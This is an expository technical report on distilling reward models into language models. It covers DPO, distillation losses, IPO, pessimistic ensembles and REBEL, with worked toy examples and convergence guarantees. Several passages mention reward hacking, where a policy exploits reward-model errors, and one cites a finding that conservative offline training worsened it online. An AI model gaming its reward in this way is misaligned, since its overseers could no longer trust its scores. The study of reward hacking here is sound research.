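# Distilling reward models into language models: methods and their convergence guarantees

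## Preferences, reward models and the policy they define

Reward-model distillation is a method of training language models on human preferences. Developers first collect people's choices between pairs of responses and use them to fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model (the student) by supervised learning until its own probabilities reproduce the scores from the reward model (the teacher), or the preference probabilities that those scores imply. Distillation replaces only the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method for training on human preferences.

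### Language models as policies

A language model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Work on reward distillation mostly treats the complete response as a single action, so a policy here is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, π0, a model already fine-tuned on good example responses.

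Real models have too many possible responses to list, so this report uses a toy case throughout. It has one prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. But the comparisons are noisy. Annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in a summarisation study and 72% in a study of instruction following, according to figures cited in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). A preference model therefore has to predict the probability that a person will prefer one response to the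 other.

The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. Chess ratings rest on the same formula with different units. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Let the three responses have rewards 1, 0 and −1. Then a beats b with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, b beats c with the same probability, and a beats c with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881.

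In practice nobody knows the scores, and developers estimate them. They typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a linear layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the network to minimise the logistic loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss(r) = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If the model scores *a* one point above *b*, the loss is 0.313 when the label favours *a* and 1.313 when it favours *b*. Over many labels, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. So if people choose *a* in 73.1% of comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.731/0.269), or about 1.

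The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two answers being compared. Rewards of 101, 100 and 99 would fit the same data exactly as well as 1, 0 and −1, because the common factor e^100 cancels from the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry fraction. More generally, adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone leaves the loss unchanged, so no amount of preference data can determine f(x). If an answer to one prompt has a reward of 3 and an answer to another has a reward of 2, we therefore can't tell from the rewards which answer is better. But the scale of the rewards matters, because doubling all three would raise the probability that a beats b from 0.731 to 0.881.

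The model assigns each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

### The objective and its solution

A reward model can be used to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which in the toy case answers a every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that better rewards would not cure it. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, any probability on b or c would still lower the expected reward. When the reward is learned, the policy may also exploit the reward model's errors, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the usual reason for a remedy.

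The remedy is a penalty for moving away from π0, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)],

with the sum running over all responses. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. The KL-regularised objective, for one prompt, is

J(π) = (average of r(x, y) over y from π) − β · KL(π || π0).

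The temperature β > 0 sets how much reward a given departure from the reference must earn.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Writing both terms as one sum gives

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π0(y | x))].

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log{π(y | x) / [π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)]}.

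This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets does not sum to one over responses. Call its sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference-tilted target. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

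With β = 1 the toy case works out as follows, with Z ≈ 1.733.

| Response | π0 | Reward | π0 · exp(r) | Target π* | log(π*/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| b | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| c | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The objective is 0.300 at the reference policy, 0.307 at the policy that always answers a, and 0.550 (log Z) at the target policy. Always giving the best response therefore scores barely higher than no training. Lowering the temperature β moves the target toward always answering a. The probability of a under the target is 0.568 at β = 5 and 0.919 at β = 0.5.

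How much the penalty protects against a bad reward model is disputed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a last-resort hedge that limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs omit it. Regardless of this dispute, the penalty is also useful for distillation because it turns a reward function into a definite distribution that a student can learn.

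### Two directions of KL

The divergence in the rewritten objective is the reverse KL, KL(π || π*), which has the learned policy first and the target second. The forward KL is KL(π* || π). For the policy that always answers a, the reverse KL is 0.243, while the forward KL is infinite because the target gives b and c some probability and the policy gives them none. Forward KL penalizes a student for missing responses that the target would produce, while reverse KL penalizes it for producing responses that the target makes very unlikely. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) describes how reverse KL therefore pushes a student of limited capacity to concentrate on the target's most probable regions.

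If the model class contains the target, an assumption called realisability, both directions have the same optimum. If it does not, the two directions can select quite different models, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) stress in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*.

Forward and reverse KL also differ in the samples they need. Minimising forward KL is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses from the target, whereas reverse KL, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) observes, requires fresh responses from the learner. When the teacher is a reward model, forward KL is hard to use because it is difficult to sample responses from π*.

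### Why Z is out of reach, and how it cancels

In the toy case Z is a sum of three numbers, but for text it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π0, so one could estimate it by sampling, but the estimate varies widely when the temperature β is small. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov et al., a response that scores one point higher than another counts e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as much, so a few rare responses can dominate the average. One also cannot build π* token by token, as a language model does, because the formula scores only complete responses.

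The way out is that Z depends on the prompt and on nothing else. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π0(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Subtract this equation for b from the same equation for a, and the last term disappears:

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β log[π*(a | x)/π0(a | x)] − β log[π*(b | x)/π0(b | x)].

The table confirms this, since the entries in its last column are the rewards minus 0.550 and the gap between a and b is still 1. The preference data identified only comparisons within a prompt, so the cancellation loses no information from the data.

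Any policy π, optimal or not, has an implicit reward, β log[π(y | x)/π0(y | x)]. Computing it requires only running the response through both models and summing its token log-probabilities under each. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if π0 gives every response nonzero probability, each family of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt has exactly one member of this form. A language model can therefore represent any such family in principle, though a particular network may be unable to.

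### Direct preference optimisation

Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts the implicit reward into the logistic loss in place of a separate reward model. For a pair with a recorded winner and loser,

DPO loss(π) = −log σ(β log[π(winner | x)/π0(winner | x)] − β log[π(loser | x)/π0(loser | x)]).

Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight equal to the probability, under the policy's current implicit reward, that the loser would win. At the start, every implicit reward is zero and the weight is one half. At the target in the toy case, a wins 73.1% of its comparisons with b and each win pushes with weight 0.269, while b wins 26.9% and each win pushes with weight 0.731, so the pushes cancel and training stops.

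Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) on a film-review task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, DPO beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, but the results showed that a supervised loss could compete on the regularised objective. DPO's weakness comes from the preference labels, because with finite data its loss also has degenerate solutions.

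### What distillation adds

Distillation keeps DPO's implicit reward but brings back an explicit reward model to supply the training targets. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) trains the student policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in the teacher's scores. For the pair (a, b), the target is 1. The student can instead match the preference probability 0.731, a soft label that replaces a single win or loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) treats both as cases of one method, which compares the student's implicit reward difference with the teacher's reward difference using a loss that is zero only when the two are equal.

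In the toy case, ten human annotators might split seven to three on a and b, or five to five, but the reward model returns the same difference every time. Kim and colleagues call distillation noiseless in this sense. However, the teacher was trained on noisy, finite data, and its errors pass into the targets. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes the reward model as a preference simulator. It uses the expected label directly instead of sampling artificial labels from the simulator, which avoids extra randomness. Its target omits π0. The pairs also need no human labels, developers can compute all the scores for a fixed dataset in advance, and the teacher can be much larger than the student because it isn't needed after training.

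"Distillation" more often means training a student to copy the next-token probabilities of a teacher language model. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) shows that this is also a form of KL-regularised reward maximisation, in which the reward for each token is the log-ratio of teacher to reference probabilities. A reward model only scores finished responses, so it has no next-token probabilities for the student to copy.

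Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to decide which of the policy's own responses to make more likely, and it keeps trying to increase the reward minus any penalty. In distillation, the scores are targets for the student to match, so it is an error for the student's implicit reward difference between two responses to be either larger or smaller than the teacher's.

Convergence guarantees for these methods bound the error in terms of the number of samples n (a statistical rate), the number of training rounds K (an iteration rate), or both. *Beyond RLHF* proves a statistical rate of order 1/n for the forward KL between target and student. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proves an iteration rate of order 1/K for the shortfall in expected reward, provided that each round solves its regression problem exactly. For DPO repeated on fresh responses, Kim and colleagues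 combine both kinds of rate, bounding the error by the larger of two terms. The first falls roughly in inverse proportion to the batch size of each round, and the second shrinks by a constant factor with every round. Once the second term is smaller than the first, further rounds improve the bound only if the batches grow.

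## Offline regression on reward differences, with one reward model or several

In the toy case, DPO converges to the right ratio only because b sometimes beats a. But most real datasets have only one label for each pair. If the annotator preferred a to b, then a won 100% of the recorded comparisons, and no finite reward difference gives a win probability of 100%. Fisch and colleagues address this problem with the simplest form of reward distillation.

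### Why DPO's optimum lies at infinity

Suppose that no response appears in more than one preference pair in a dataset, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response, so it can set their probabilities independently. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The DPO loss is then the average of −log σ(Δᵢ). Each term keeps falling toward zero as Δᵢ grows, and since the pairs share no responses, the policy can raise every Δᵢ at once. Minimizing the loss therefore sends every Δᵢ to infinity. This is Proposition 1 of Fisch and colleagues, and it holds for any temperature β > 0. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches this degenerate solution but doesn't prevent it.

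An infinite difference requires only that the loser's probability go to zero while the winner's stays above zero. Any policy that gives every loser zero probability and every winner some, however little, is therefore a global optimum (their Corollary 1). Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

In the toy case, suppose the dataset is a single label preferring a to b, and β = 1. Consider a policy that answers c 99% of the time, a 1% of the time and b once in a million. Its implicit reward difference between a and b is log 6,000, or about 8.7, and its DPO loss is 0.00017. The target policy π* has a loss of 0.313. The first policy has a much lower loss even though it nearly always gives c, the worst response, which appears in no comparison.

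To examine whether training would actually end up there, Fisch and colleagues study a deliberately crude language model in which a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, regardless of order. Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the only training pair marks "the cat sat" as preferred to "the cat ran". The shared words cancel from the loss, so gradient descent raises the score of "sat", lowers the score of "ran" by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. At the start, each of the 64 possible three-word responses has probability 0.016. Once the score of "sat" has risen by 3, "the cat sat" has probability 0.002 and "sat sat sat" has 0.75. In this model, the preferred response is never more likely than the one that repeats its most distinctive word. The problem is worst when the preferred and rejected responses are similar, so stopping early protects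 those pairs but undertrains the model on the others.

These assumptions don't hold exactly, since real networks share parameters across responses and pairs sometimes overlap. But a model with billions of parameters, trained on one or two labels per pair, comes fairly close to meeting them, and several groups have seen the probability of preferred responses fall during DPO training.

### A squared loss with a finite target

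The remedy is to give each pair a finite target. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, Fisch and colleagues use

distillation loss(π) = {[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [β log(π(y₁ | x)/π0(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π0(y₂ | x))]}²,

averaged over a distribution ρ of prompts and response pairs. The first bracket is the teacher's reward difference and the second is the student's.

For a and b, where the target difference is 1, an untrained student has a difference of 0 and a loss of 1. The loss is zero at a difference of 1 and rises to 4 at a difference of 3, where the gradient pushes the difference back toward 1. The policy that answers c 99% of the time, which had a DPO loss near zero, has a distillation loss of about 59. If we hold the probability of a at 0.784, the distillation loss is smallest when b has probability 0.173, its value under the target policy, whereas DPO would push b's probability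 to zero.

The reward model can have the same problem, because developers train it with the same logistic loss. If each pair has only one label, a flexible enough network trained for long enough would keep widening the gap between the two scores. Fisch and colleagues respond that an explicit reward model is easy to regularise. Its scores are at least finite, and developers can stop its training early or make it smaller without changing the policy. The protection therefore depends on how well they regularise the reward model, because the squared loss trains the policy to match whatever score differences the reward model has learned.

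### When the minimiser is the right policy

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues states that, for any β > 0, a policy with the lowest average distillation loss of all possible policies also maximises the KL-regularised objective J. The theorem assumes that the reward is finite, that π0 gives every response positive probability, and that ρ gives every pair of responses positive probability for every prompt.

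The proof is short. The reference-tilted target π* reproduces every reward difference exactly, because Z cancels, so its loss is zero on every pair. A squared loss can't be negative, so any other minimiser π must also have zero loss on every pair that ρ can produce. For any two responses this means

log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) = log π*(y₁ | x) − log π*(y₂ | x).

The ratio π/π* is therefore the same for all responses to a prompt. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the ratio is one and π = π*.

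The proof only needs ρ to include each pair, so how often a pair occurs makes no difference. Frequency matters if the search covers only the policies that one network can represent and none of them matches every difference. Reducing the error on some pairs then increases it on others, and the common pairs count for more.

The condition on ρ is much harder to meet. Suppose the dataset compares only a and b. Zero loss fixes their ratio at (0.5/0.3) · e, or about 4.53, and leaves the probability of c completely free. All these policies fit perfectly:

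| Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Distillation loss | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.550 |
| 0.655 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.384 |
| 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.900 | 0 | −1.973 |

The last policy has no training error, yet it is much worse than the reference policy, which has a J of 0.300. Distillation therefore fixes only one of the two parts of DPO's degeneracy. It prevents infinite ratios, but probability can still move to responses outside the data.

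The full condition is stronger than necessary. Comparing a with b and b with c is enough, since those two differences add up to the difference between a and c. In general, the comparisons only have to link all the responses, directly or through other responses. This hardly helps for text, because no dataset links more than a tiny fraction of the possible responses. The model's behaviour on the rest depends on how it generalises.

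Another way to determine the free probability is to estimate Z. Kim and colleagues describe the A*-PO algorithm, by Brantley and others, which estimates the optimal value (β log Z here) and so needs no pairs. In the toy case, once log Z is known to be 0.550, the probabilities of a and b follow from their own scores as 0.784 and 0.173, which leaves only 0.042 for everything else. The drawback is that the estimate of Z is noisy.

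Theorem 1 identifies the policy that minimises the loss averaged over the whole of ρ. It doesn't involve the sample size n, so it gives no bound on how far a student trained on 30,000 pairs might be from that policy. It also takes the reward as given, so if the teacher's difference between a and b is 2 when it should be 1, that policy will reproduce the error. *Beyond RLHF* adds that the squared loss has no clear statistical justification, and that nothing in the argument favours it over alternatives such as the absolute difference. This is true of Theorem 1, because the same proof works for any loss that is zero only when the two differences are equal. The choice of loss matters only when the student can't match every difference.

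### Value-based calibration and IPO

Two other research groups independently arrived at the same squared loss. REBEL applies it to fresh responses from the current student. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it offline and starts from a different problem. DPO and similar methods use only the order of two responses, so they treat a pair with nearly equal scores the same as a pair with very different scores.

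Mao and colleagues' method, value-based calibration, first divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, which they estimate by sampling responses from the fine-tuned model. In the toy case the standard deviation under π0 is 0.78, so the target for a and b rises from 1 to 1.28. This gives each prompt its own temperature, β times the standard deviation. They introduced the division to stabilise training when rewards are spread differently across prompts. But it discards the scale of the rewards, which is meaningful in the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards were 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the target would again be 1.28, although people would barely be able to tell the responses apart.

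The experiments compared value-based calibration with DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with 8 sampled responses per prompt for dialogue and 16 for summaries of Reddit posts. DPO was trained on responses ranked by the same reward model. With GPT-4 as judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Two PhD students who compared responses without knowing which method had produced them also favored value-based calibration, by 7 and 17 points. The gain was larger on summaries, where the reward model was more accurate (73.3% against 67.8% on dialogue), as one would expect of a method that relies on the size of the scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using scores instead of rankings, because value-based calibration also gives extra weight to the pairs with the largest errors.

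A public reward model scored value-based calibration's outputs higher than PPO's about 78% of the time on both tasks. That gap is much wider than the one between DPO and PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, and may be partly due to a weak PPO baseline.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) is a special case of the regression in which the target is a constant. Azar and colleagues designed it as a more robust alternative to DPO. For each labelled pair it minimises

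{log[π(winner | x)/π0(winner | x)] − log[π(loser | x)/π0(loser | x)] − 1/τ}²,

where 1/τ is the same for all pairs. This is distillation from a teacher that puts every winner ahead of its loser by β/τ. The target is finite, which removes the infinite ratios, but it ignores how much better the winner is.

A constant target also causes problems when comparisons overlap, as Fisch and colleagues show. Suppose a beats b and b beats c, and 1/τ is 1. IPO puts each response one unit above the next, so a is 2 above c. Adding the label that a beats c should leave this unchanged, since it agrees with the order, but IPO sets the target for that gap to 1 as well, and the best fit shrinks it from 2 to 1.33. A reward model that scores the responses 1, 0 and −1 gives the third pair a target of 2, so all three targets agree.

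### Several teachers and the worst case

A single teacher may simply be wrong. Fisch and colleagues therefore extend the method to a set S of plausible reward models and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable one. For one prompt, their pessimistic objective is

maximise over π the minimum over r in S of [(average of r under π) − (average of r under π0)] − β · KL(π || π0).

The expression in square brackets is the policy's advantage over the reference. Subtracting the reference's average matters because preference data don't determine each reward model's overall level. Without the subtraction, the minimum might always fall on whichever model happened to give low scores.

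Each reward model r in S has a reference-tilted target policy, π_r. By Theorem 2, the solution is the target closest to π0, as measured by KL(π0 || π_r).

To see why, fix one reward model and find the best policy for it. The maximum of J is β log Z, so after subtracting the reference's average reward, the best achievable value is β log Z − (average of r under π0). From the formula for π_r,

log[π0(y | x)/π_r(y | x)] = log Z(x) − r(x, y)/β.

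Averaging this over responses from π0 and multiplying by β gives the same quantity, so the best achievable value under r is β · KL(π0 || π_r). For the original toy rewards, this value is 0.550 − 0.300 = 0.250. If we can swap the maximum and the minimum, the solution is the target with the smallest value.

The swap is valid if S is convex, meaning that S contains every weighted average of its members. A finite list of two or more different reward models isn't convex, and the theorem can fail for such a list. Suppose a second reward model gives a, b and c rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The two models then disagree about whether a or b is best.

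| Policy | a | b | c | Advantage, first model | Advantage, second model | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target of first model | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.442 | −0.127 | −0.319 |
| Target of second model | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 | −0.102 | 0.238 | −0.224 |
| Target of a weighted average | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.054 |

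The second model's target is closer to the reference (a KL of 0.116 against 0.250), so it is the solution given by the theorem. But its worst-case objective is −0.224, while keeping the reference policy would give 0. The true solution is the last row, the target for an average with weight 0.35 on the first model and 0.65 on the second. It keeps a's probability the same and moves half of c's probability to b, which is an improvement under both models. If S also contains all the averages, the theorem gives this policy correctly.

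Fisch and colleagues recommend using the smallest set S that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward, which is sensible but hard to check when the true reward is unknown. If S is too small, it may contain no good approximation to people's real preferences, and pessimism over its members then gives no protection. With a very large S, almost any change to the policy scores badly under some model in the set, so the policy hardly moves from the reference policy π0. In the extreme case, S contains two models with exactly opposite rewards. Their average is zero everywhere, so the pessimistic solution is π0 itself.

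### The loss that developers actually train

Searching only among exact targets is impractical, so Fisch and colleagues relax the problem. They minimise

(smallest distillation loss over the reward models in S) + λ · KL(π0 || π).

The KL term makes the objective pessimistic, even though the student may match whichever reward model it fits best. This term amounts to supervised training on the reference model's own outputs.

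This term also constrains the probability that plain distillation leaves free. For the dataset that compares only a and b, the policy with the smallest KL(π0 || π) among those with zero distillation loss gives c a probability of 0.2, the same as the reference does. This policy (the middle row of the earlier table) has a J of 0.384, which is below the optimum because the data contain no evidence that c is bad, but higher than with no training.

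Even with a single teacher, the added term is a form of pessimism. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing the relaxed loss solves the nearest-policy problem for a larger, implicit set of all reward models whose differences match the teacher's to within some average squared error. For one teacher this set is convex, so the swap in Theorem 2 is valid. For several teachers it is a union of such sets, which need not be convex, and the link to the worst-case objective is looser. In practice they also choose the best-fitting teacher separately for each small batch of examples, so one student can follow different teachers on different batches.

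The same KL term can be added to DPO without any reward model. For a single pair, if we hold the winner's probability fixed and estimate the KL from the two responses, the optimum is finite, and the student's implied probability that the loser would win is λ/β. If λ is a tenth of β, every recorded winner gets an implied 90% chance of winning, whether the choice was obvious or close, whereas a reward model can set a different target for each pair.

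This method has no guarantee in terms of n, but Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) prove one for a pessimistic ensemble of policies in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split the preference data into separate parts and train a cautious version of DPO on each. Apart from a correction for each prompt, they then give every response the lowest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When prompts and responses are finite in number and the policy can treat each separately, the amount of data they need depends on how well the data cover the single policy they want to match, whereas for ordinary DPO it depends on coverage of every policy in the class. Exact sampling takes extra computation because it draws responses from one member and rejects some, and it takes longest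 on prompts where the members disagree.

### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested their methods on Reddit post summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Because people's real preferences are unknown, they trained an "oracle" reward model on the human labels and treated it as the truth, using it both to relabel all the pairs and for the final evaluation. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of cases, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

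They then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won 20%, 30%, and so on up to 80% of the time. The oracle labeled every pair and only the selection of pairs was biased, but a student could still wrongly learn that short summaries are good. The sets with low percentages are the harder test because the oracle itself tends to prefer longer summaries.

Six methods competed on each set:

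| Method | Reward models | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Logistic loss on the labels |
| IPO | None | Squared loss with a constant target |
| p-DPO | None | DPO loss plus KL(π0 \|\| π) |
| d-DPO | One, trained on the same 30,000 pairs | Distillation loss |
| dp-DPO | One, trained on the same 30,000 pairs | Distillation loss plus KL(π0 \|\| π) |
| e-DPO | Five, trained on subsets with different length biases | Smallest of the five distillation losses plus KL(π0 \|\| π) |

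In the five subsets used for e-DPO, the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model, and the policies first trained on human-written summaries. The researchers chose β for each method on validation data, from values between 0.01 and 100. For the pessimistic methods, they raised the KL weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, but in a later check with e-DPO, a constant weight worked about as well.

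Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. Where the longer summary won half the time or less, including in the balanced set, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO was generally the best. Where the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, the simple d-DPO did best and again beat DPO and IPO significantly.

The result for d-DPO is the most informative about distillation itself. Its teacher was trained on the same 30,000 biased pairs as DPO, so the gain can't have come from extra labels. The KL term doesn't explain the gain either, since p-DPO had that term and showed no benefit relative to the distillation methods. The test does favour a learned teacher in one respect, because the oracle was also a reward model built on PaLM 2 XS. The teacher therefore had the right form to imitate it, which isn't assured with human preferences.

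e-DPO owes much of its success to how its ensemble was designed. When the training set favoured short summaries, the student most often matched the teachers whose subsets favoured long ones. Those subsets were possible because even the most biased training set had about 6,000 pairs in which the longer summary won, enough for a subset of up to 7,500 pairs in which it won 80% of the time. But the researchers had to know that length was the problem to build them. When they instead used checkpoints from different stages of one reward model's training, the ensemble brought no gain. The experiment therefore supports ensembles that vary along a known bias, but does not show what to do when the bias is unknown.

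### Helpfulness without an added bias

On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, where the researchers added no bias, the differences were small. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, judged the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
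| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

When the judge compared them directly, distillation from one teacher tied exactly with DPO, and distillation from the ensemble led by 2.8 points. Distillation therefore improves average responses little on ordinary data, and the stronger reason to use it is that it offers protection when the preference data are skewed.

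That protection may not last if developers then train the model by reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of reasoning models led to worse reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors) during later online training. This contradicts the common assumption that a policy kept closer to the reference offline will also be safer online. The problem arose on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

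## REBEL: repeated regression on the model's own responses

In offline distillation, the reward model never scores responses outside the dataset, so training can't correct a student that drifts toward them. Gao and colleagues' REBEL (short for "regression to relative reward") addresses this by running the same squared-loss regression in rounds, each on new responses from the latest policy.

### One round

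Let π_k be the policy after k rounds, starting from π0. The next round has four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample two responses y₁ and y₂ from π_k.
2. Score both with the reward model.
3. Train a new policy π to minimise the loss below.
4. Make the result, π_{k+1}, the policy to sample from and the new reference.

REBEL loss(π) = {[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_k(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_k(y₂ | x))]}².

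This is the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues with π_k in place of π0. The second bracket therefore measures only the change since the last round and is zero at the start of every round. In the toy case, the first round makes a 4.53 times as likely as b, as offline distillation does. The second round multiplies this ratio by another factor of e, giving 12.3.

Only one of the two responses has to come from the current policy. The other can come from any base distribution μ, such as a dataset of human-written answers.

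### An exact round as mirror descent

Suppose training brings the loss to zero for every pair of responses. As in offline distillation, the result is then the reference-tilted target, but with π_k as the reference:

π_{k+1}(y | x) = π_k(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x),

where Z_k(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy maximises the average reward minus β · KL(π || π_k).

This is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method in which each step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. Here the penalty is the KL divergence, and the approximation is exact because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities.

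Expected reward never falls from one exact round to the next, and its shortfall from the maximum shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. To see why, multiply K updates together. The result is proportional to π0 exp(K·r/β), which is the policy that maximises the average reward minus (β/K) · KL(π || π0). It must do at least as well on that objective as a policy that always gives the best response, whose KL divergence from π0 is log[1/π0(best | x)]. Therefore

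shortfall in expected reward ≤ (β/K) · log[1/π0(best | x)].

In the toy case with β = 1, the bound after three rounds is 0.231 and the actual shortfall is 0.031.

### The link to natural policy gradient

A real network can't set each probability separately, so a round consists of gradient steps on shared parameters. The ordinary policy gradient moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. But parameter changes of the same size can alter the policy drastically or hardly at all. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes, in KL divergence, as the parameters move. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

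Gao and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient approximately solves REBEL's regression. If we replace log π(y | x) by its linear approximation around the current parameters, the loss becomes an ordinary least-squares problem, whose minimum-norm solution is a natural-gradient step of size 1/β. REBEL runs a standard optimiser on the original squared loss, so it needs neither the approximation nor the Fisher information matrix. If the toy policy has one adjustable logit per response, the approximation is exact and the two methods agree.

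The second response also reduces noise in the gradient. Some prompts get high scores whatever the response, and subtracting the second response's score removes that common part.

### The guarantee

No training run reaches zero loss on every pair. The main theorem of Gao and colleagues asks for less, and compares REBEL with any chosen policy (the comparator) under two conditions:

- **Regression error.** After every round, the average loss on fresh pairs, with one response from π_k and one from μ, is at most ε.
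- **Coverage.** The comparator never gives a response more than C times the probability that μ gives it. This C is the coverage coefficient.

At least one of the K policies then satisfies

(comparator's average reward) − (policy's average reward) ≤ 2A·√(log N / K) + √(10·C·ε).

N is the number of possible responses, and A bounds the difference between the implicit reward learned in any round and its average under the current policy. The proof assumes that the first policy is uniform over all responses and sets β = A·√(K / log N).

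The first term shrinks as K^(−1/2), slower than the 1/K of exact rounds. The second doesn't shrink with more rounds, and it depends heavily on coverage. If the comparator always answers a and μ is π0, C is 2, and an ε of 0.0005 keeps the second term at 0.1. If μ gave the best response only once in a million samples, keeping the term at 0.1 would require an ε of one billionth. Coverage matters this much because an error on a response that μ rarely produces adds almost nothing to the measured loss, but the comparator may give that response every time.

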